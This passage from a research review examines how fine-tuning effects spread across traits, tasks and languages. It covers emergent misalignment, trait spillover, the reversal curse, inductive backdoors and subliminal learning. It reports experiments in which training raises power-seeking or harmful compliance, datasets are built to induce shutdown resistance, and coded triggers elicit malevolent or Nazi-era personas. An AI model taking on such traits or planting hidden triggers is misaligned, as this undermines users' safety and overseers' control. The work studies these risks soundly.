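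It isn't clear why the later layers transfer less. The researchers also made an unmodified model unsafe by adding a direction to its activations at one layer at a time. This worked best in the middle of the model, and the slope did not fall consistently with depth. So the layer where an intervention most easily produces unsafe answers is not necessarily the one where training spreads them furthest. (In a separate test on answering questions about Wikipedia passages, later layers again gave shallower slopes, so the effect is not specific to harmful advice.)

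A developer cannot use text embeddings or activation distances to predict how transfer will differ between training the first layers and training the last layers. Both use the same text, test questions and original model, so these measures are identical, yet out-of-domain rates can differ by 28 points. Tangent-space overlap could in principle account for the difference, because it depends on which parameters training can change, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not calculate it.

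### Twenty-four traits at once

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between traits instead of domains. Their 24 traits include power-seeking, narcissism, cooperation, neuroticism, risk-taking and a preference for rule-based ethics. They raised one trait at a time in Qwen3.5-9B, in its pretrained version, and in the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, then measured all 24 traits.

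They had four ways to raise a trait: a system prompt that asked for it, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded answers with high scores for the trait. Not every model received all four. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100. If s is the score for a test question, the spillover from trait A to trait B is

$$S(A\to B)=\frac{1}{\sigma_B}\Bigl[\overline{\operatorname{logit}\bigl(q_{\text{after}}\bigr)}-\overline{\operatorname{logit}\bigl(q_{\text{before}}\bigr)}\Bigr],\qquad q=\frac{s+0.5}{101}$$

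The logit, log(q/(1 − q)), stretches the ends of the scale much as the probit does. The bars denote averages over the test questions for trait B, and σ_B is the standard deviation of the logits for that trait. If σ_B is 2, a rise from 50 to 73 on every question gives a spillover of about 0.5.

Here too, runs that changed the trained trait more tended to change other traits more, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The average change in other traits was about a quarter of the change in the trained one. Hunter and colleagues excluded runs that had barely raised the trained trait.

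They then compared ways to predict spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The right-hand column below converts each rank correlation into the chance of correctly picking the larger of two randomly chosen effects. This conversion assumes that predictions and effects jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, so it is only a guide.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | Chance of ordering two effects correctly (%) |
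|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | 76 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 | 70 |
| Average effect of training on the other traits | 0.58 | 70 |
| Reinforcement learning on the trait | 0.42 | 64 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | 62 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | 61 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 | 58 |
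| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 | 56 |

The best predictor requires training another model on the same data. A developer could do this with a small model before training a large one, but would still have to run every test. System prompts take much less compute because they involve no training. Examples in the prompt were less dependable, predicting fine-tuning well in the pretrained Qwen model (0.67) but poorly in the version trained as an assistant (0.16).

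Hunter and colleagues gave Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, the definitions, test questions and scoring instructions for all the traits, but none of the results. They told it to apply various theories of generalisation, and its predictions correlated with the results at between 0.21 and 0.35. Telling it to use no particular theory worked about as well as the best of them.

Models may predict side effects better when they can read the training examples and have fewer effects to choose from. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each produce one of eight behaviours outside their apparent subject, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour in 63% of trials and a leading language model in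 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. The search selected for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so both figures may understate how well people and models would predict the effects of typical fine-tuning data.

The human correlations come from personality research, which has found, for example, that people who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on narcissism. Opus 5.5 used such findings to make a forecast for every pair of traits. The correlation between forecast and measured transfer rose to about 0.41 on the pairs with the strongest human evidence. But some forecasts had the wrong sign. For example, training on cooperation made the models less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests.

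### Drift

Some of those changes may have little to do with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues define drift as the average change in a trait when they train the model on the other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift was +0.56 for willingness to help with harmful requests and -0.99 for caring about the user. Cooperation training changed these traits by +0.84 and -0.52, averaged over the three models. The figures cover different sets of models, so one cannot simply subtract them, but much of the apparent effect of cooperation could be drift.

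Drift predicts nearly the same spillover into trait B whichever trait A the developer trains. It uses no information about how A and B are related, yet its correlation with spillover was 0.58, as high as that of system prompts. A distance measure with a correlation of 0.4 would seem useful on its own but would predict spillover less well than a measure that ignores which trait was trained.

Part of the drift seems to undo the training that made the model an assistant. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with how far the pretrained model differed from the assistant on each trait. Some of this correlation is built in, because both quantities subtract the assistant's original score, but it was still 0.72 after allowing for that score. A developer with access to the pretrained model could therefore estimate the drift before fine-tuning. An earlier comparison of emergently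 misaligned models with their pretrained version also supports this explanation, though more weakly.

Neutral training data produces only part of the drift. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each model on data built the same way but not aimed at any trait. The resulting changes correlated with drift at 0.46 and were generally smaller. In Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, caring about the user fell by 0.34 rather than 0.99.

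The model that wrote the training answers may account for some of the remaining drift. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models had written without instructions to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of two of these models, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but a third had no clear influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the trait examples in the main experiment, so all the trained copies may have picked up some of its manner along with the intended trait. Repeating the experiment with examples from several models would show how much of the drift depends on which model wrote them.

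Drift is also visible in activations. In another early version, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on each of 24 traits and measured the average shift in its activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, including those for traits expected to be opposites. About half the length of each shift lay along one direction shared by all 24. After the researchers removed that direction, the shifts for supposedly opposite traits were still no more opposed than random pairs.

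### Unequal transfer in the two directions

Distance alone does not determine transfer, because distance is the same in both directions and the effects of fine-tuning often differ. The effect of training A on B had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of training B on A. For example, training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training on narcissism changed honesty and humility by only -0.08.

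Noise from single training runs cannot fully explain the lack of strong symmetry. Fine-tuning results from different models correlated at about 0.69, so the measurements were reproducible enough to reveal a strong symmetry if one existed.

One can work out how much a given asymmetry limits distance as a predictor. The best that any symmetric measure can do is to predict the average of the two effects for both directions. If the correlation between the two directions is r, the correlation of that prediction with the actual effects is

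$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

With r at 0.18, the limit is approximately 0.77, since Hunter and colleagues used rank correlations and a slightly different rule for some negative effects. Their result therefore rules out a pure distance account, but a symmetric measure could still outperform everything in the table.

Drift can make a symmetric relation look asymmetric. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run raised the tendency to claim sentience by 0.72 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. Suppose training on either trait adds 0.3 to the other. Training on caring would then raise claims of sentience by 1.02, while training on claims of sentience would lower caring by 0.69. These effects have opposite signs even though each trait adds the same amount to the other. Unequal training strength can also create asymmetry, because a strongly learned trait moves its neighbours more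 than a weakly learned one. A fairer test of distance would subtract each trait's drift, divide by how far training moved the target, and then check how symmetric the results are.

The mirror-image prediction did much better under reinforcement learning, at 0.56. The traits are the same under both methods, so distances between their definitions cannot explain the difference. The reason may be that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which removes the influence of another writer's style. The experiment did not separate this from the other differences between the two methods.

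### Tests that leave out the near end

Hunter and colleagues tried to keep each trait's test from measuring other traits. For instance, a question about whether to disobey an order to shut down might test power-seeking as well as self-preservation. They wrote a high-scoring and a low-scoring reference answer for each question, then scored both answers on every other trait. They removed or rewrote any question whose two answers differed clearly on more than one unintended trait.

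The filter makes it easier to interpret the results as changes in separate traits. But traits are close partly because they share situations, so the filter also removes much of the gradient at short distances. If transfer is large between close traits and roughly constant beyond them, distance will predict little in a study of the more distant traits. Some overlap remained, and the researchers acknowledge that a few traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are inherently related. Also reporting the spillover on the discarded questions would show how much of the gradient the filter removed.

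They also did not try distance between text embeddings as a predictor. The closest they came was having Opus 5.5 assume, as one of the theories they gave it, that traits are directions in activation space and that spillover follows the angles between them. But Opus had to guess those angles because it could not measure activations.

### Similarity measured before training

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether measured similarity predicts transfer in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding. They trained four pretrained models, two Olmo 3 models and two Qwen3 models, on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and tested each resulting model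 on all 66.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They tested the models on situations in which two values recommend different actions. They expressed an increase in support for a value as a share of the largest possible increase, and a decrease as a share of the largest possible decrease.

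The similarity between embeddings of short descriptions of each value barely predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The correlation improved substantially when the same embedding model was given example responses that followed or violated each value, and the difference between their embeddings was used instead. The best measures based on the original model's activations reached 0.45. One of these uses the average difference between activations on responses that support a value and on responses that oppose it.

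Descriptions may fail to predict transfer because they reflect a value's topic more than the behavior it requires. For example, one value in the set is to acknowledge uncertainty when information may be outdated, and another is to answer well-established questions without unnecessary hedging. Their descriptions should be fairly close because both concern confidence, but a model that over-applies the first will violate the second, and this conflict is visible in example responses.

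The activation result also meets several of the requirements for a fair prediction. The similarities come from models that have not yet learned the value and example responses that are separate from the training data. Liu and colleagues chose the layer by how well adding the value's direction there changed the model's behaviour, without looking at the correlation with transfer. Neighbouring layers mostly gave very similar results.

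A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to ordering two effects correctly about 65% of the time, on the same assumption as before. Transfer between these values was more symmetric than between the 24 traits after fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues calculate that a perfect symmetric measure would reach 0.89. Asymmetry therefore cannot explain most of the gap between 0.45 and 0.89. Chance differences between training runs are also unlikely to explain it, since results for different models agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 when both models had the same kind of training. Correlations between results from the two kinds of training were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within one model. As in the study of 24 traits, the training method mattered more than the choice of model.

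Something like drift may also contribute to the 0.45 correlation. In Qwen3-8B, preference training on a value closed an average of 33% of the remaining gap for that value. Support for the other values changed by an average of 18% of the largest possible change, counting rises and falls alike. All 66 values describe a good assistant, so some of those changes may come from the model learning to be a good assistant, whichever value the researchers trained. A similarity measure can then correlate better with transfer by giving higher scores to values that rise after any training. Subtracting each value's average change before calculating the correlation would show how well similarity predicts the part of transfer that depends on the training target.

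Liu and colleagues also used activations to group values into categories, which is closer to a taxonomy than to a continuous distance. Their grouping was better than two existing classifications at separating values that have different effects on the other values. Each grouping's score is the number of standard deviations by which it beats random groupings with the same category sizes. Their four categories scored 2.61, compared with 1.62 for a classification that draws on theories of human values and 0.95 for one that groups text embeddings.

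## Transfer of skills between tasks and languages

Accuracy on a test can usually fall as well as rise, so experiments on skills can detect negative transfer, which experiments on rare harmful behaviour mostly cannot. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, found plenty of it. They trained nine LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, each on 10,000 examples from a single dataset, and tested each adapter on all the kinds of data. The datasets cover mathematics, programming, comparing two sentences, detecting toxic language and judging the sentiment of reviews. Grouping the results by how closely the test data match the training data gives these averages (without a second version of one test):

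| Test data | Number of pairs | Average change in accuracy (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 9 | +31.1 | +7.8 to +49.7 |
| Another dataset of the same kind | 10 | +6.2 | -23.6 to +25.7 |
| A different kind of data | 62 | 0.0 | -57.7 to +20.4 |

On average, transfer falls with distance, and most of the drop occurs as soon as the dataset changes. But the ranges overlap so much that the kind of data poorly predicts transfer for any one pair. Training on programming raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on Goat, a set of arithmetic exercises, raised it only to 13.4%. Training on mathematics problems, however, lowered accuracy on programming by about one percentage point.

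Measured similarity was no better at predicting transfer. Krishna and colleagues compared the datasets using text embeddings of their meaning and style. MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, was very similar to the mathematics training data, but training on it barely changed accuracy on GSM8K. Product reviews from the retailer Flipkart were very different in style from the mathematics data, yet training on them raised accuracy to 14.6%.

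### Length and labels

Answer length could explain why programming helped more than arithmetic. The arithmetic data, Goat, has short answers, while the programming exercises and school problems have long ones, and a model that writes out its working is more likely to solve a problem with several steps. The adapters' answers tended to be between the original model's and the training data's in length. However, training on reviews mostly left answer length on other tasks unchanged, so length doesn't explain why reviews helped with mathematics. Krishna and colleagues think that the reviews made the model better at parsing sentences. The gains were larger on problems with certain grammatical structures, but this evidence is suggestive at best.

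The label proportions also affect the scores. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, so a model would get that score by calling every review positive. The adapters trained on film reviews and on toxic language scored 86% and 84%, up from 64% for the original model, but much of this gain could come from answering "positive" more often. The MNLI adapter scored 6%, about what a model would get by calling every review neutral.

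In a more direct test, the researchers raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to half. The resulting adapter was 57.8% accurate on film reviews, compared with 77.2% for the adapter trained on the original mix. Both adapters learned to judge the sentiment of product reviews, so the similarity between product and film reviews cannot explain the 19-point difference.

A model trained on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels did about as well on other tasks as one trained on the right labels. This is weak evidence that labels don't matter, because both models scored about 49% on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%. The Amazon adapter in the main experiment scored 69%.

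### The same task in another language

Translated tests let researchers change the language while keeping the task the same. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on one benchmark in one language at a time. They then tested the models on the other combinations of benchmark and language.

| What differed from training | Mean change (points) | Median change (points) | Tests that improved (%) | Tests that lost over one point (%) |
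|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | +1.63 | +0.79 | 67 | 11 |
| Task only | -1.57 | -0.04 | 39 | 31 |
| Both | -1.23 | -0.09 | 35 | 28 |

Changing both the task and the language reduced performance no more than changing the task alone, so the effects of the two distances were not additive. The median changes on tests of other tasks were small, so the average loss comes from a minority of large drops.

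The effect of training these models in one language on their scores for the same task in other languages depended heavily on the task. Scores rose by 10.5 points on a benchmark of social bias and by 4.2 on factual accuracy, barely changed on programming, and fell by 3.2 on mathematics.

Transfer between tasks also differed by direction. Training on factual accuracy lowered scores on other kinds of task by 2.6 points on average, but training on those tasks raised factual accuracy by 0.1 points.

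Training in Turkish, Dutch or Ukrainian seemed to help other languages most on the same task, although these three are not closely related. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain this, because the social-bias benchmark, which showed large gains, exists in only a few languages, including Turkish and Dutch. In another analysis, Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe Turkish as a mixed and often harmful source language, so these rankings are not settled.

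The choice of model accounted for 51% of the variation in transfer to other tasks in the same language, the training data for 8%, and the test for 9%. Distances computed from the texts alone cannot explain the variation due to the choice of model.

### Arabic and its relatives

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested relatedness more directly. They fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. They then asked the models 100 questions in each of three other Semitic languages (Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). Each question had four numbered answers, and the number to which a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

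Five of the models improved by only 0 to 2.3 points on average. The other two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, improved by 33.5 and 22.0 points. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b. The last column shows its score without training when it could reason in writing before answering.

| Language | Original accuracy (%) | After Arabic training (%) | With reasoning, no training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
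| Amharic | 30 | 52 | 61 |
| Hebrew | 41 | 85 | 88 |
| Maltese | 32 | 73 | 90 |
| Japanese | 55 | 84 | 92 |
| Korean | 56 | 88 | 91 |
| French | 58 | 91 | 96 |

The Semitic languages gained an average of 36 points and the others 31, but the Semitic languages started lower, so they had more room to improve. Training removed an average of 55% of the errors in the Semitic languages and 72% in the others. For the smaller gpt-oss model, the figures were 56% and 54%. Neither model shows a special benefit for relatives of Arabic.

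Haj Ahmed and colleagues also fitted a regression to all seven models. After controlling for original accuracy, the estimated gain for Semitic languages was 8.2 points lower than for the other languages, with a standard error of 3.5. This result does not show that relatedness does harm.

The Qwen models also started low on Amharic and barely improved, which lowers the estimate for Semitic languages because the regression fits one line to all the models. Sharing a type of script with Arabic, as Hebrew does, made no clear difference either, with an estimated advantage of 4.9 points and a standard error of 4.2.

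The researchers conclude that the models learned the task format from training, rather than anything about Semitic languages. In their view, the gpt-oss models could already understand the passages but were bad at answering immediately with a single digit. Training on Arabic fixed this, and so did reasoning before answering, which is why both helped the same models by similar amounts.

The format explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that there is no Semitic advantage. Reasoning can also help a model work out the answer. Qwen3-8B, for instance, gained 16 points on Maltese from reasoning but lost 2 after training. Every prompt also began with an instruction in Arabic, so the models may partly have learned to follow that instruction. Arabic was the only training language, so it is unclear whether French training would have helped Hebrew just as much,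 as the format explanation predicts.

### Seven tasks about the same cities

The experiment with invented cities in *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning* eliminates differences in subject matter. Park (2026) describes it more fully in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. A small model learned seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by several. Each city was identified only by a code. The model never saw the cities' coordinates, but Park could recover them from its activations with a simple linear formula.

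Park then taught the model about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one task at a time, and tested whether it could use the cities in the other tasks. The model improved on all the tasks after training on angles, but after training on distances it could use the new cities only for distances.

To look for an explanation, Park trained a separate model on each task alone and compared their representations using CKA. Training on one task tended to help more with another when their representations were more similar, though the relation was noisy. The distance task had the least similar representations. This similarity can be measured before fine-tuning, but doing so requires training a new model from scratch for every task, which would be impractical for a large language model.

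Park expected training on two tasks to work at least as well as training on the better one alone, but combinations that included the distance task did worse. They also left the new cities out of place in the model's internal map. A formula fitted to the other cities misplaced them by nearly ten times as much as when training had not included distance. A model that learned the Atlantic cities from the start placed them normally, so their location was not the problem.

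Tasks can therefore share the same internal map when the model answers questions, even though training on one task stores new information somewhere the other tasks don't use. Park describes the findings as correlational, and the evidence of harm comes from one unusual task in a small model.

### The same data, a different starting model

The result of fine-tuning can depend on the random seed used in pretraining, even when the fine-tuning data and test are the same. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its pretraining data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, took ten public versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differ only in their seed and fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The test required combining two facts, such as a person's city and that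 city's country, for people whose facts the model had learned only separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across these versions, and from 0.21 to 0.32 across ten versions with 160 million parameters.

The semantic distance between the training facts and the test questions was the same for every seed, so it cannot explain these differences. Chance in fine-tuning could explain some of them, but a larger experiment suggests that pretraining matters more. Yang and Park pretrained 278 copies of the city model and taught each a new task involving angles. The training questions used cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the copies' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. For most of the copies they rechecked, changing the order of the fine-tuning data made much less difference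 than changing the pretraining seed.

Activations differ between seeds, so a measure based on them could predict which copies would do well. Simple geometric measures of the activations barely correlated with performance. A predictor fitted to the activations placed 7 of the 15 best copies in its top tenth, much better than chance but fewer than half.

Yang and Park also changed the representations directly. Giving the model each city's true coordinates raised test accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while giving it shuffled coordinates left accuracy at 0.17. Training two weak copies to match a strong copy's activations raised accuracy to about 0.28, but training them to match its outputs did not help. In the smaller Pythia model, matching a strong version's activations in a late layer raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. These interventions are good evidence that representations cause part of the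 difference in transfer, but they do not identify which property of a representation matters.

### Shared computation or shared subject matter

A skill is largely a procedure for getting from a question to an answer. Training affects other outputs through shared parameters, so a skill should transfer to tasks that use a similar procedure, whatever their subject. For example, adding prices and adding distances may use nearly the same procedure, while two tasks about the same cities may use different ones.

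Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, studied this idea earlier with 67 grammatical tasks and models of 27 to 203 million parameters. To train on one rule with little effect on the rest of the language, they took the gradient for a grammatical sentence and subtracted the gradient for a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They then compared several predictors of transfer between tasks. These are the correlations in the largest model:

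| Predictor | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Similar gradient directions | 0.69 |
| Use of the same parameters | 0.39 |
| Same grammatical category | 0.33 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.16 |

Two tasks that use the same parameters can interfere with each other if they require changing those parameters in opposite directions. When a model was trained on one task involving irregular word forms, such as using them as verbs, it lost about 97% of the accuracy it could lose on another, such as using them as adjectives. A taxonomy would have predicted that these tasks help each other, because they belong to the same grammatical category.

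The high correlation for gradients is partly expected from the linear approximation described earlier, and it shows that the approximation works fairly well for small models and narrow grammatical tasks. Shared subject matter could be one reason the gradients are similar, but the correlation does not identify the causes.

In *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, Gao (2026) argues that overlap between the internal features for two tasks explains transfer better than the distance between their data. Across Gao's six pairs of language tasks, the correlation between overlap and error is -0.97. But the reported Wasserstein distances, one of the measures Gao rejects, have a correlation of 0.96 with error. Six pairs are too few to distinguish between the two explanations, especially as some of the target tasks may be harder than others.

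A better test would vary computation and subject matter independently. Suppose a developer trains a model to add up prices. The developer could then test it on adding up distances, which requires the same computation on a different subject, and on identifying the more expensive of two products, which requires a different computation on the same subject. The questions should all require answers of similar length and form, because otherwise a benefit from practicing the format could be mistaken for a benefit from practicing the computation.

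Another copy of the model could be trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled between them. Its training data would have the same format, answer lengths and proportions of answers, but no correct sums to learn from. Subtracting its results would give a better estimate of how far the skill itself transfers. If shared computation matters more, this estimate should be higher for adding distances than for comparing prices, and gradients from the original model should predict the difference better than text similarity does.

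## Cases that break the pattern

Some results contradict the idea that transfer weakens as semantic distance grows. A fine-tuned model can fail to transfer a fact to a restatement of that fact, and its behavior can change on subjects that seem unrelated to its training data.

### The same fact in reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on invented facts about invented celebrities, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. In one set of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest model then gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

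| Order in training | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Scoring only exact answers could hide a weak effect, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no detectable difference. Using more data, other models, or extra facts stated in both orders did not help either. Yet GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so such failures need not come from an inability to make the inference.

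Something similar happens with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because Berglund and colleagues did not know what GPT-4 was trained on, and texts that mention the parent first are probably rarer.

The question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" concerns the same person, work and relation as the training sentence. A taxonomy or a human rater would put the two at almost no distance, which implies almost full transfer. The gradient account allows for no transfer if the model uses one set of parameters to get from the name to the work and another to get from the work to the name, because the two gradients are then at right angles and training on one direction does not help with the other.

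Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the effects of meaning and name order by training small models from scratch on invented families. The training text stated relations both ways for some families and only one way for others, such as "A is the father of B". When asked who the son of A is, which keeps the names in the trained order, models in the best settings answered correctly over 95% of the time, although no sentence about that family used the word "son". Accuracy dropped substantially when the question reversed the names. Since the models had evidently learned how "father" and "son" are related, Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to predicting text from left to right.

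Researchers disagree about how fundamental this limit is. Diffusion language models fill in missing words anywhere in a text, and the one that Zhu and colleagues tested did not show the reversal curse. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which reversal still fails in models that can use the words on both sides of a gap. One explanation it lists is how much the forward and reverse questions share representations, which would make the failure a matter of distance, though not distance in meaning. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, report a different model design that overcomes the curse without specially augmented data. Ma, Huang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, dispute that ordinary left-to-right models are bound to fail.

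*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* suggests that some of the successes involve little transfer. Its experiments indicate that reversal works only when training explicitly makes the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for, which means the model has already practised the reverse direction.

The reversal curse is still a problem. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) works around it by scoring each possible answer in the direction the model knows, which gives more accurate answers than asking in reverse. Hunter and colleagues cite the reversal curse and work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) as showing surprising failures to generalise true beliefs that a model could infer from its training data.

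A model should not reverse every statement it learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms of a statement does not always give a valid inverse. For example, a model that learns that robins are birds should not say that birds are robins. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each apply to only one person.

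### Old bird names and unpopular tastes

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model gives a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were still the nineteenth century. It listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

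Training on the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia had a similar effect: the model answered as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes made its answers on politics partisan and pro-Israel. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a version of the German-city result in Qwen3-14B, which began to produce German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted. The researchers checked that their models showed the broad behaviour before using them, so the result confirms that the effect can occur in other models but doesn't show how often it does.

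Training a model on one behavior can produce the opposite behavior in another context. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the Terminator's malevolent goals from that film. In another experiment, models learned to act as particular US presidents in response to coded prompts. Depending on the random seed, only some training runs extended this to presidents missing from the data, even though semantic distance was the same in all the runs.

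Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular aesthetic tastes, including in music and architecture. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Popular tastes expressed in the same contexts and with the same force had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the model stated them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held in Qwen2.5-32B.

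A reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become evil or just contrary, since many harmful opinions are also unpopular. If it had learned to say unpopular things, the distance between its training and test answers would be much smaller than it looks. The reader proposed looking at opinions that are unpopular but ethical, which a contrary model should keep and an evil one should abandon. However, some of the standard questions ask for practical advice, and harmful advice is harder to explain as contrariness.

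### A love of wolves in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data and the test share no subject matter. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything except numbers and trained a student model on the sequences, and the student sometimes came to prefer the same animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but appeared for only a few animals in the open model they used.

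In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found subliminal learning for more animals after varying the adapter rank, which sets how many parameters an adapter has. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, which differed between animals, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a teacher model that preferred wolves mentioned wolves when asked for preferences, all at rank 32.

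| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt (%) | Tested with an empty prompt (%) | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

In each column, the two students trained under other prompts give similar rates, so those rates probably reflect how each prompt affects any Qwen model, with little contribution from the number sequences. The preference transfers from number sequences to animals, a very distant topic, but nearly disappears when the name in the system prompt changes. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

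The trait also affects very little of the text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much the teacher's trait changed the probability of each token. In sequences from an owl-loving teacher, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total change. An embedding of the whole sequence would mostly reflect the rest of the text.

### Close in the model's own terms

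One reply to all these cases is that the two subjects only look far apart to people. Old bird names and the telegraph belong to the same era, the two Terminators share a character, and the teacher and student in subliminal learning come from the same original model. On this view, such pairs are close in the model's own representations, so transfer still weakens with distance.

For the bird names, Betley, Cocola and colleagues give an explanation in Bayesian terms. A modern assistant would almost never answer only with archaic names, so the data strongly favour a nineteenth-century persona. They do not favour a persona that is old-fashioned about everything (G) over one that is old-fashioned only about birds (B), because both give the same answers to every training question. If D is the training data, then

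$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(B)}$$

If an answer is 50 times as probable from a nineteenth-century persona as from a modern assistant, ten such answers favour the nineteenth-century persona by about 10¹⁷ to 1. They don't change the odds between G, which speaks from the nineteenth century in every context, and B, which does so only when naming birds, because both personas would give the same answers. Those odds depend entirely on how probable each persona was under the model before fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably nobody like B, so G should be more probable. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also suggest that B may require a larger change to the parameters, as other researchers found for narrowly bad medical advice.

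A shared origin can matter for a different reason. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, which moved its parameters by εg, where g is the gradient of the trait. If J holds the gradients of the number outputs, those outputs changed by εJg. A student that starts from the same parameters and trains to match these outputs moves by ηεJᵀJg in its first step, where η is the learning rate. The trait therefore changes in the student by

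$$g\cdot\bigl(\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,g\bigr)=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jg\rVert^2$$

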